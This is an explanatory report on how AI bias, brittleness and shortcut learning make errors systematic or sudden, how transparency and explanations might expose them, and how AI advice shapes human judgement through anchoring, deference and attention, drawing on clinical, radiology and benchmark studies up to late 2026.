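# How AI bias and brittleness affect human decisions, and how far transparency exposes them

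## What are AI bias and brittleness, and what does transparency mean here?

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, warning or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use it to rank patients by risk, employers to sort job applicants, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and armed forces to identify targets in images. It relies on the person to catch the software's mistakes, which bias and brittleness make hard. AI bias is error that runs consistently in the same direction on a recognisable kind of case. Brittleness is a sharp drop in performance when conditions fall outside those the developers built, trained or tested the system for. Transparency, broadly, means giving people the information they need to notice either problem.

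Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe a hypothetical nurse on a night shift in an understaffed surgical wing. Alarms have gone off all night, mostly for nothing, and an AI dashboard that rates vital signs second by second helps the nurse decide which ones matter. It tags one chart "low risk", so the nurse moves on. Minutes later, the patient's oxygen drops to a dangerous level. After rushing to stabilise the patient, the nurse finds that the algorithm had missed a slow, steady rise in heart rate over several hours.

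The three authors, who study human-machine systems at Ohio State University, invented this nurse, but the failure is realistic. According to Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), models that predict death in hospital failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in a set of test cases. The study's researchers created those cases to test how the models respond as a patient gets worse, so the figure is not a count of patients missed on real wards. The university's statement that 66% of critical injuries would go unnoticed if hospitals used such models goes further than the tests support, and it ignores the possibility that a nurse might notice them.

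### Random error, bias and brittleness

Any predictive tool makes mistakes, and many of them have nothing to do with bias. Suppose a tool estimates the risk of collapse for a hundred patients whose true risk is 30%. If its estimates scatter, 25% here and 36% there, and average out at 30%, the error is random. If it puts every patient with a slowly climbing heart rate at 20%, the error is systematic. In symbols, the bias on a kind of case K is the average gap between estimate and truth over the cases in K:

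b(K) = E[estimate − truth | case in K]

Random error can make individual gaps large but still leave b(K) near zero, because it balances out on average. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) also distinguish systematic distortion from random error in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST.

Whether a tool counts as biased depends on the choice of K. A tool that runs ten points too low for older patients and ten too high for younger ones has no bias over an even mix of the two, and someone who knows only its overall record will not suspect a problem. TechTarget's *Study: ML mortality prediction misses 66% of severe injuries* reports a similar pattern in the Virginia Tech models, which overestimated moderate injuries and underestimated severe ones. Transparency is more promising for bias than for random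 error, because a person who knows that the tool underestimates severe injuries can adjust for it. Correcting a random error requires some independent sign of the truth in that one case.

In everyday speech, "AI bias" usually refers only to a system treating people of one race or sex worse than others. We call this social bias, meaning AI bias where K is a group of people. The nurse's dashboard misread slow trends, which is a systematic error against the truth whether or not it affects one group more than others.

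The law classifies bias differently. Schwartz and colleagues explain that US courts look for disparate treatment, where a decision disfavours someone because of a protected trait, or disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule falls harder on a protected group. Neither test measures error. A system can also score well on past data and still be socially biased. For example, a hiring model can predict an employer's past choices almost perfectly and still give inaccurate ratings of women's ability to do the job, because the employer misjudged it. Schwartz and colleagues warn that the statistical view of bias does not capture the full range of risks.

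The standard account of brittleness is in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which a committee of eleven experts wrote for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The report defines brittleness as an AI system performing well only in situations that its programming or training data cover. In a new class of situation, the system may do badly because it over-generalises from what it learned. A difference between the data a system learned from and the cases it meets in use is called distribution shift.

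The National Academies committee also uses "bias" for some of the same failures. It gives the example of an AI that learned one adversary's military tactics and will do poorly against another because it "is biased toward its training data". In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) adopts this broad usage and counts any use of a system outside its training as a general case of bias.

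Bias and brittleness overlap because a system outside its training conditions often errs in a consistent direction. But a system can also be biased on the very population it learned from, or fail in unfamiliar conditions with errors in no consistent direction. The difference matters to users too. Someone can, in principle, measure a steady bias, document it and teach users about it. Brittleness appears in conditions where few people, perhaps nobody, have seen the system work, so a warning given beforehand may not cover them.

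### The person and the team

An operator is the person who uses or supervises an AI system during a task and can accept, reject or correct its output. Here, the operator is the nurse. A human-AI team is the operator and the system together, judged by their joint decisions. The team can make poor decisions even when the nurse and the model are each capable.

Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, despite evidence against it. A "low risk" tag works much like silence, because it signals that nothing needs a nurse's attention. Overreliance is the resulting behaviour of accepting AI output when it is wrong. A related effect is anchoring, in which a value or answer seen first pulls later judgement towards it. Legal writers tend to merge automation bias and overreliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, for instance, defines automation bias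 as the human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs. The distinction matters because an operator without this tendency can still accept a wrong answer when no contrary evidence is in view.

Situation awareness covers what the nurse saw and what the nurse made of it. The usual definition, which the National Academies committee adopted, is Endsley's from 1988. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. For the patient on the surgical wing, to use illustrative numbers, a nurse would see that the heart rate has risen from 82 at midnight to 104, understand that such a rise can mean the body is compensating for something, and expect the oxygen level to fall. The nurse in the story failed at the first level and so never reached the other two.

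Operators need awareness of the AI as well as of the patient, and for that they draw on a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves and where it fails. A mental model generally holds from one shift to the next, whereas situation awareness goes out of date in minutes. Knowing that a dashboard handles sudden drops well and slow drifts poorly is part of a mental model. Recognizing that a patient is drifting right now, so the dashboard's tag means little, is situation awareness. A nurse who had an accurate mental model but was unaware of the drift would still have moved on, and one who saw the drift but trusted the dashboard on drifts might have done the same.

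### What counts as transparency

One way a vendor could make this dashboard "transparent" is to publish a document describing its training data, test results and known weaknesses. That would be very useful to a hospital buyer or a regulator, but it would help very little for someone facing a ward full of alarms, unless earlier training had used that information to build their mental model of the system. The National Academies committee acknowledged these wider senses of transparency, including transparency about organisations, processes and data, but focused on what the person overseeing the system needs in order to do the job.

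For that person, the committee distinguished display transparency from explainability. Display transparency gives a real-time understanding of the AI's actions as part of situation awareness. Explainability gives information, "in a backward-looking manner", on the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. This report uses "real-time transparency" for information shown during the task about what the AI perceives, intends and expects, and how well it can handle the present situation. It uses "explanation" for an account of the factors or reasoning behind a particular output.

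In the nurse's case, an explanation might read "low risk, because blood pressure, oxygen and temperature are normal." This could be true, but the nurse would have to notice that heart rate is missing. With real-time transparency, the nurse might see a note that the model uses only the latest readings, not trends, and that its training data included few patients like this one. Unlike the explanation, the note addresses whether the model suits this patient and shows what the rating leaves out.

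An explanation can arrive together with the recommendation, so timing alone does not distinguish the two. In the experiment behind the nurse story, some participants saw annotations highlighting the data relevant to the patient's condition. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) refers to these annotations as explanations. Although they appeared during the task, they count as explanations here too, because they were about the patient and did not directly indicate how far to trust the model.

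The National Academies committee thought that in time-constrained work, explanations mostly help later, by improving the operator's mental model, while the immediate decision depends on the real-time display. When there is time to read and think, both can inform the decision. The committee cites Miller (2021) for the opposing view that people in demanding military settings are already too overloaded to evaluate an AI as they use it, so they must come to understand it through training and briefings beforehand or debriefings afterwards. The committee left this as a question for research, but was concerned that if a system keeps learning, the mental model an operator formed in training will become outdated.

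Confidence figures seem an obvious thing to display, and their usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the ratings it gives at 90% confidence are correct. As with bias, the average can hide large errors in some cases. A model can be well calibrated across a whole hospital but badly calibrated for patients who deteriorate slowly.

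A deeper difficulty is that an AI system may give no sign that it is operating beyond its competence. The committee asked for ways to help people understand when an AI is brittle, "particularly in cases when the AI system does not have sufficient self-awareness" to recognise its limits. Similarly, the Ohio State University group puts at the top of its preliminary design principles that a machine should convey how it is misaligned to the world even when it is unaware of the misalignment. This is less contradictory than it sounds if the display shows which data the system is using and a person who knows the ward spots what is missing.

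### Where the question comes from

The problem of monitoring automated decisions is older than machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants and flight decks where designers automated what they could and left people the rest, including the job of watching the automation. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", and her argument still holds. The computer is there because it decides faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more precise criteria, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable". But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the person has no clear basis for rejecting its decisions.

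She was doubtful about displays too. A screen can show target values against which to check the plant, but operators will not watch it if failure is very unlikely. She also noted that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so she concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The nurse's dashboard breaks this rule because its output for the one patient it handled badly looked the same as for any other.

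Four decades on, the National Academies committee applied these concerns to AI and added opacity, since people cannot easily inspect the features and logic that a machine-learning system uses and so may not detect its biases. It also rejected the assumption that the operator independently checks the AI, because the AI's advice has already influenced the operator's thinking. Endsley then gave the argument its present form in a paper whose title echoes Bainbridge's. Many of the committee's definitions come from Endsley's earlier work, so the two sources are not independent. The first of Endsley's five ironies, that AI is "still not that intelligent", is based on the ChatGPT of early 2023 and is out of date. The fourth, that people find it harder to recognize AI's limitations and biases as it grows more capable, still applies. As a remedy, Endsley argues that AI systems must be able to expose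 their own biases and learning limitations to users.

The European Union has written a version of this remedy into its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations and to remain aware of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet, and it is unclear how anyone would verify compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a continuing challenge to define when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough.

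The design advice and the statute both rest on the hope that a person who can see an AI's limits will correct for them. For that to happen, someone or something has to detect the limit, and the information has to reach the operator in time. The operator then has to take it in, know a better answer, and be free to act on it.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in a Nevada emergency department, was treating an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's AI system flagged sepsis. The nurse in charge told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid and it might end up in her lungs. Hart was told to go ahead anyway and refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised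 her blood pressure without adding fluid. On this account, Hart acted on a fact about the patient, not on any insight into the AI's limits. Even though the catheter was visible, the treatment changed only after Hart refused and a doctor happened to overhear.

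## Why are AI errors systematic, and why do they appear suddenly?

Hart could refuse the sepsis protocol because of a catheter in plain view. An operator without such a fact must judge whether the system tends to get this sort of case wrong, and that depends on how the system learned. In machine learning, developers collect past cases, attach the supposedly right answer (the label) to each, and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. They usually set aside a random share of the cases for testing. If the collection is lopsided, the model will be too, and testing probably won't reveal the problem because the test cases come from the same collection.

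### Samples, labels and designers' choices

According to the National Academies committee, AI bias most often comes from training data that deviates systematically from some norm, for instance because one kind of case is scarce. Suppose a system is right on 95% of cases from a group that makes up 90% of the data, and on 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is:

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% = 85.5% + 6% = 91.5%

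A buyer who sees only the 91.5% has no reason to suspect that the system gets four in ten cases wrong in the smaller group, or that those errors might be biased towards, say, missed diagnoses. Training can widen the gap between the groups. One extra point of accuracy on the larger group adds 0.9 points to the total, as much as nine extra points on the smaller group. A developer who tunes for overall accuracy will therefore favour the larger group whenever improving accuracy for one group reduces it for the other. Checking the groups separately helps only if the test is big enough. A test of 200 cases would include only about 20 from the smaller group, so the measured accuracy for that group could easily be 50% or 70% by chance.

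A larger sample will not help if the labels are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined labels in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers then judged each flagged example, or a random sample in the two largest datasets. On average, about half the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated average error rate across the datasets was at least 3.3% (the National Academies report gives 3.4%), ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a very large collection of doodles.

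Northcutt and colleagues found that those errors were mostly systematic. A tiger, for example, is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". Random errors at a rate of 3% might have been tolerable, but larger models reproduced these systematic ones more than smaller models did. On the mislabelled images, larger models scored better against the original labels and worse against the corrected ones. This did not change how models ranked on the existing benchmarks. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, however, a 6% rise in the prevalence of mislabelled examples would have been enough to put a smaller network ahead of a larger one. These were image classifiers of the 2010s, but the problem is general, because a system judged against mistaken labels scores higher when it repeats the mistakes. The hiring model that learned an employer's misjudgement of women is an extreme case,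 because its labels were the employer's own prejudiced decisions.

Designers' decisions can also make errors systematic. The National Academies committee cites work by Cummings and Li that identified at least ten significant subjective decisions in building a machine-learning system, any of which could affect the system's quality. The committee knew of no accepted practice for evaluating these decisions. One familiar decision is where to set the cut-off at which a risk score triggers an alarm. Lowering the cut-off produces more false alarms but fewer missed cases, so whoever sets it also decides which kind of error the system will tend to make.

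### Shortcuts

A system can also learn the wrong thing from a decent sample with correct labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In its example, a simple network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

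A network could sort the training pictures correctly in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Tests on similar pictures cannot show which rule it has learned. The network's design also affects which rules it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a type that looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have relied on position.

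Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognised cows on grassland but failed to recognise a cow at the beach. Cows spend most of their time on grass, so a million ordinary photographs of cows will contain the same link between cows and grass as a thousand.

A model that detects pneumonia can be less accurate on X-rays from hospitals it wasn't trained on. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested them on new images from those two places and from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with the disease above a randomly chosen image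 without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The 0.931 score was misleading even for the hospitals the model was trained on. The same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. It could score higher on the combined images than on either set alone only by gaining from comparisons between images from different hospitals. Those comparisons were easy because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones.

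Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. By the study's counts, about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without it came from NIH. Draw one of each at random, and the rule ranks them correctly 0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 73% of the time. About 25% of the time both images come from the same hospital, so the rule has to toss a coin. Its AUC is therefore:

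0.73 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured a score of 0.861 for this rule. A network that could recognise the hospital could therefore get most of its score without learning anything about pneumonia. When the team trained a network to recognise the hospital, it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Geirhos and colleagues mention one possible clue, a metal token that appears on a particular hospital's scans.

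None of this proves that the pneumonia model used the shortcut, so the team tested it with training sets that had the same overall pneumonia rate, 5%, and differed only in how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on data from the two training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times as much pneumonia as the other, the model scored higher on data from those two hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

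The headline drop calls for some caution. Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Models trained on images from just one hospital performed significantly worse at the other large hospital but not in Indiana. The researchers also could not rule out that other differences between the sites contributed to the drop, but the result of the controlled experiment is hard to explain without a shortcut.

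### Why the failure is sudden

The pneumonia model did not change between the first two hospitals and Indiana. Its flaw from the start was that it used the hospital as a clue to the disease, which raised its score as long as the clue was a good one. A failure like this looks sudden to the people using the system because the conditions that hid the flaw have changed. Such a change is called distribution shift, and it can be as ordinary as a different mix of patients. If the 91.5% system is moved to a clinic where the smaller group makes up half the patients, its overall accuracy falls to 77.5%, even though its accuracy on each group stays the same.

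A model can perform worse on later images even when the software, the institution and the disease stay the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays at a single institution. It scored an AUC of 0.76 on images from the collection used to train it, which covered February 2020 to February 2021. On a second collection from the same institution, which ran until January 2022, it scored 0.67.

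A tiny change in the input can also cause a sudden error, because a classifier has to turn a continuous score into one of a few answers, and a small shift in the score can change the answer. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes experiments in which four black and white stickers made a vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and others in which changing a single pixel produced a wrong label. The researchers in those experiments were trying to fool the systems, but Cummings also lists ordinary conditions that defeated the vision systems of the time, including snow on lane markings and a branch across a sign.

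### Does machine learning lack top-down reasoning?

Cummings thought brittleness had a deeper cause than bad data. Cummings argued that machine learning "fundamentally lacks" top-down reasoning, which fills gaps from experience and expectation. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a human driver sees the visible parts through bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from what the senses deliver, and uses top-down reasoning to infer where the rest must be. Training a system on more images of snowy lanes might fix that problem, but engineers would then have to do the same for each new surprise.

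Cummings gave the example of a driverless shuttle that crashed because a lorry ahead was slowly reversing. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have, but the shuttle could not reverse and had no rule for the situation. Cummings expected that working out even a simple alternative plan would remain beyond machine learning "at least for the foreseeable future". Drawing on Pearl and Mackenzie, Endsley made the related argument in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that systems that learn patterns from data have no model of causes, so they cannot properly predict events or generalise to new situations.

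The view that machine learning systems only assemble patterns from the bottom up has not held up as a general claim. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this view directly. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, and the system has to explore, work out the goal, model how the game behaves, and plan. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The system wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

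Gary Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, accepted that Astra builds them. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the robustness of that ability "THE key question", and it is the key question for operators. A system playing a turn-based game has time to compute each move and doesn't have to deal with snow on its sensors, so success there does not show that a car will cope with a hidden lane marking. Many operators also use systems very different from Astra. A hospital's risk score, for example, may come from a much simpler model that Cummings's description could still fit.

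### Uneven ability in late 2026

The strongest models now fail in different ways. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in one test setup and 70.3% in another. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize. Human testers can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

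OpenAI had seen the same effect on a weaker model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the official setup. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels, so the lower score had understated its ability. But an operator gets whichever setup the vendor or the IT department chose, and may not know that other setups exist.

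More computing effort usually improves a model's score, but not always. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% on the GDP.pdf test at high effort but 28.0% at the highest setting. This is one result on one test and may not mean much, but someone who turned up the effort for an important document would not have expected a lower score.

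Models also differ in how often they guess when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and lets them decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the "hallucination rate" as the proportion of incorrect guesses when the model does not know the answer. Accuracy, a separate measure, is the share of all questions the model gets right. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one other model had higher accuracy.

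Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Of every 100 questions, it missed 42, giving a wrong answer to about 5 and declining the other 37. About one in fourteen of the answers it gave was wrong. A model that also got 58 right but guessed at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would give about 25 wrong answers, or three in ten of its answers. The test questions are hard, so neither figure predicts error rates in everyday use, but two models with the same number of correct answers can differ fourfold in the share of their answers that are wrong. An operator can see when a model declines, which is the obvious kind of failure Bainbridge wanted, but a wrong guess looks like any other answer unless a display gives some reliable sign of doubt.

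### Why human experience is a poor guide

People judge one another's competence by what they find hard themselves. If a colleague can read a very difficult scan, it is reasonable to trust them with an easy one, because human skills tend to build on each other, but AI skills don't necessarily develop this way. Before OpenAI changed the settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but was scoring poorly on two-dimensional puzzle games. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. A person immediately recognizes a cat in a picture even if someone has given it an elephant's skin. Geirhos and colleagues report that standard image networks of the time classified it as an elephant, because they relied on texture and largely ignored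 shape.

Human intuition can help people anticipate some AI errors, since noisy data can confuse machines as well as people, but it cannot reveal which cue a system relies on. A radiologist at Mount Sinai would look for pneumonia in the lungs and would have no reason to think that the hospital's markings mattered. Endsley points out that even developers often don't know which features their system uses, and that users, most of whom didn't develop it, know even less. Users have to build their mental model of the system from experience, and they often get it wrong.

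That experience also goes out of date. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Between Argon and Carbon, accuracy rose by ten points and the guessing rate nearly tripled, so a user who had learned that Argon almost never guesses would have been relying on something less true of Carbon. Artificial Analysis also found that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

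An operator can draw the wrong lesson from a system's mistakes even if the system never changes. Suppose someone handles 20 cases a day with the 91.5% system and always finds out afterwards whether it was right. On an average day, 18 cases come from the larger group and produce 0.9 errors, and 2 come from the smaller group and produce 0.8. Over 20 working days, that is 18 errors in the larger group and 16 in the smaller. The operator would also have to count the cases the system got right to notice that it is eight times as likely to be wrong about the smaller group.

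## How does AI advice change a person's judgement?

Suppose a pathologist looks at a tissue slide and estimates that 30% of the cells are tumour cells. An AI system estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 45%. This could happen in several ways. The pathologist may have anchored on the AI's figure, starting from 60% and adjusting down too little. They may have looked again for tumour cells and found more, without looking equally hard for healthy ones. The system may have outlined one region and drawn their attention away from the rest. Or they may have deferred to the software because they thought it counts cells better than they do. These causes need different remedies. Hiding the AI's figure until the pathologist has made an estimate might reduce anchoring, but it would not change the mind of someone who believes the software counts better.

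### Anchoring or deference?

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a numbered wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel had nothing to do with the question, so any influence it had on their answers was a mistake. AI advice usually contains information, and Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that using information is not a bias, even when it makes a particular decision worse.

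Collins's main example comes from *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), in which Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class and gave them an AI prediction for each student. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose the practice cases to match. Its true accuracy on the test set was 66.5%, and the researchers cut it to 58% in the experiment by reversing eight predictions. Workers disagreed with the reversed predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to answer than when they had 10. The researchers took this as evidence that time helps people adjust away from an anchor, in this case the AI's prediction.

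Collins replies that the workers had good reason to follow an AI they believed to be 85% accurate. Some arithmetic supports this. Take a worker who would be right 65% of the time alone (an invented figure) and who disagrees with the AI about a student. If the two make errors independently, the odds that the AI is the one that is right are:

(0.85 × 0.35) ÷ (0.15 × 0.65) ≈ 3 to 1

Given what the workers knew, they should have followed the AI. But at its true accuracy of 58%, the odds in the AI's favour fall to about 0.7 to 1, and they should have kept their own answer. The experiment could measure only disagreement, which, as Collins notes, does not show whether people adjusted from an anchor or deferred to the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to.

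People's deference to an AI depends, as it should, on how good they think the AI is and how good they think they are. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, cite their earlier finding that people followed an AI more when they were told it was more accurate, although its real accuracy never changed. In an exploratory analysis of 206 trials from 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. Kokje and colleagues also cite Fysh and Bindemann, who found that AI judgements about faces influenced people even after they were told to ignore them, which looks more like anchoring than deference.

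Deference can also hide a person's uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 863 people. Those who received AI advice were much less willing to say they did not know. Higher stakes made people somewhat more willing to say so, with or without AI advice, but did not significantly reduce the effect of the advice. This is a problem for oversight because people who admit they don't know can ask a colleague.

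When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, which the researchers call a moderate anchoring effect. A pathologist who moves from 30% to 45% after seeing an AI estimate of 60% gives the advice a weight of one half. The researchers acknowledge that this weight is generally rational for independent, well-meant advice, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards the advice.

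The best weight to give an AI's estimate depends on how accurate it is compared with the person's own. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent, the average error is smallest when the weight on the AI is σ²(person) ÷ [σ²(person) + σ²(AI)], where σ is the typical size of each one's errors. If a pathologist is typically off by 20 points and an AI by 10, the best weight on the AI is 400 ÷ 500, or 80%, so one half would be too low. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure increased the AI's influence. Anchoring could explain this, but people could also be sensibly giving the AI more weight because their own estimates are worse when they hurry.

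Collins goes further and says that people usually rely on AI too little, since it often outperforms both the person and the team. That is fair on average, but people should rely on a biased system more for some groups than for others. The system in the previous section was right on 95% of cases from one group and 60% from a smaller one. A person who is right 65% of the time on both should nearly always defer to it in the larger group and keep their own answer in the smaller. If they know only that it is 91.5% accurate overall, they will reasonably defer in both.

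### What a mark does to attention

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found an effect of AI advice that is hard to explain as sensible use of information. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The screen showed the AI's confidence in each finding, with a red triangle beside any finding at 60% or more. The triangle gave no information beyond the number, and a finding at 61% is barely more likely than one at 59%. Yet radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the 60% threshold and 20% of those just below it.

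The triangle did not cause all of that jump. A second group of radiologists made their diagnoses before seeing any AI output and hardly ever revised them, yet they reported 40% of the findings just above the line and 25% just below it, presumably because the findings themselves differed. In the researchers' statistical model, the jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start and 11 for the others, so the triangle probably accounts for about 13 points. It may have anchored the radiologists' judgement or just drawn their attention. The effect came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

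Eye tracking gives more direct evidence about attention. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. The researchers arranged the boxes themselves but described them as AI output. When a box was correct, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. By contrast, a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, which Matsumoto's team cites, found that readers with AI support covered less of the breast. Matsumoto's three radiologists all read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so familiarity may explain part of the differences between their readings.

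Leaving out a box can affect a radiologist's judgement as much as drawing one. Twelve of the X-rays had a nodule but no box anywhere. One radiologist found eight of these nodules in the session without boxes but only two in the session with them. The other two radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes. The first radiologist was also the fastest, typically taking about 5 seconds over an image with a correct box, while the others took 13 to 15. Three radiologists and twelve images are too few to establish a general rate, but the results show how much radiologists can differ.

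The National Academies committee cites experiments in which people tended to choose a target that automation had cued, even when it was the wrong one, and to miss targets without a cue. Patterson and Kunar (2024) explain in *The message matters* that bright marks on a mammogram capture attention and cover some of the tissue. Readers who use systems that add these marks miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when the system fails. According to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, these effects are especially strong when the marks are present from the start, and weaker when they appear after the reader has made a first decision.

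### Looking for support

The National Academies committee concluded that people often anchor on an AI's recommendation and then gather information to support or contradict it. If they look mainly for support, they will usually find some, because most cases contain evidence on both sides. The nurse on the surgical wing, for instance, could have backed up "low risk" with several normal readings.

AI advice can also support a mistake the person has already made. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) calls this false confirmation, a term from Rosenbacke's study of medical professionals who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. In that study, almost none of the physicians changed a wrong diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. In their own experiment with 28 pathology experts, Rosbach and colleagues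 found that experts aligned more closely with the AI when its estimate was close to their own mistaken one. This is weaker evidence of the AI's influence than it seems, since an expert who merely repeats a first estimate will also end up close to an AI that shares it, but the experts also became more confident.

An AI that agrees with a person's wrong answer can make them less likely to accept correct advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with advice from two AI systems. Teams with a wrong answer normally failed to take up correct advice about a third of the time, but this rose to 64.5% when one of the AIs repeated the team's mistake.

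### Why a human check is not independent

A second check is valuable because it can catch what the first one missed, which depends on the two failing on different cases. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of cases and the person on 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on:

0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of cases

Now suppose the person is wrong on 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong. Both are then wrong on:

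0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of cases

The person now catches four in ten of the AI's errors instead of eight in ten. Their overall error rate could still be 20% if they are wrong on about 16% of the cases the AI gets right. An employer who tested the person and the AI separately, then multiplied their error rates to estimate how often both are wrong, would get a third of the true figure.

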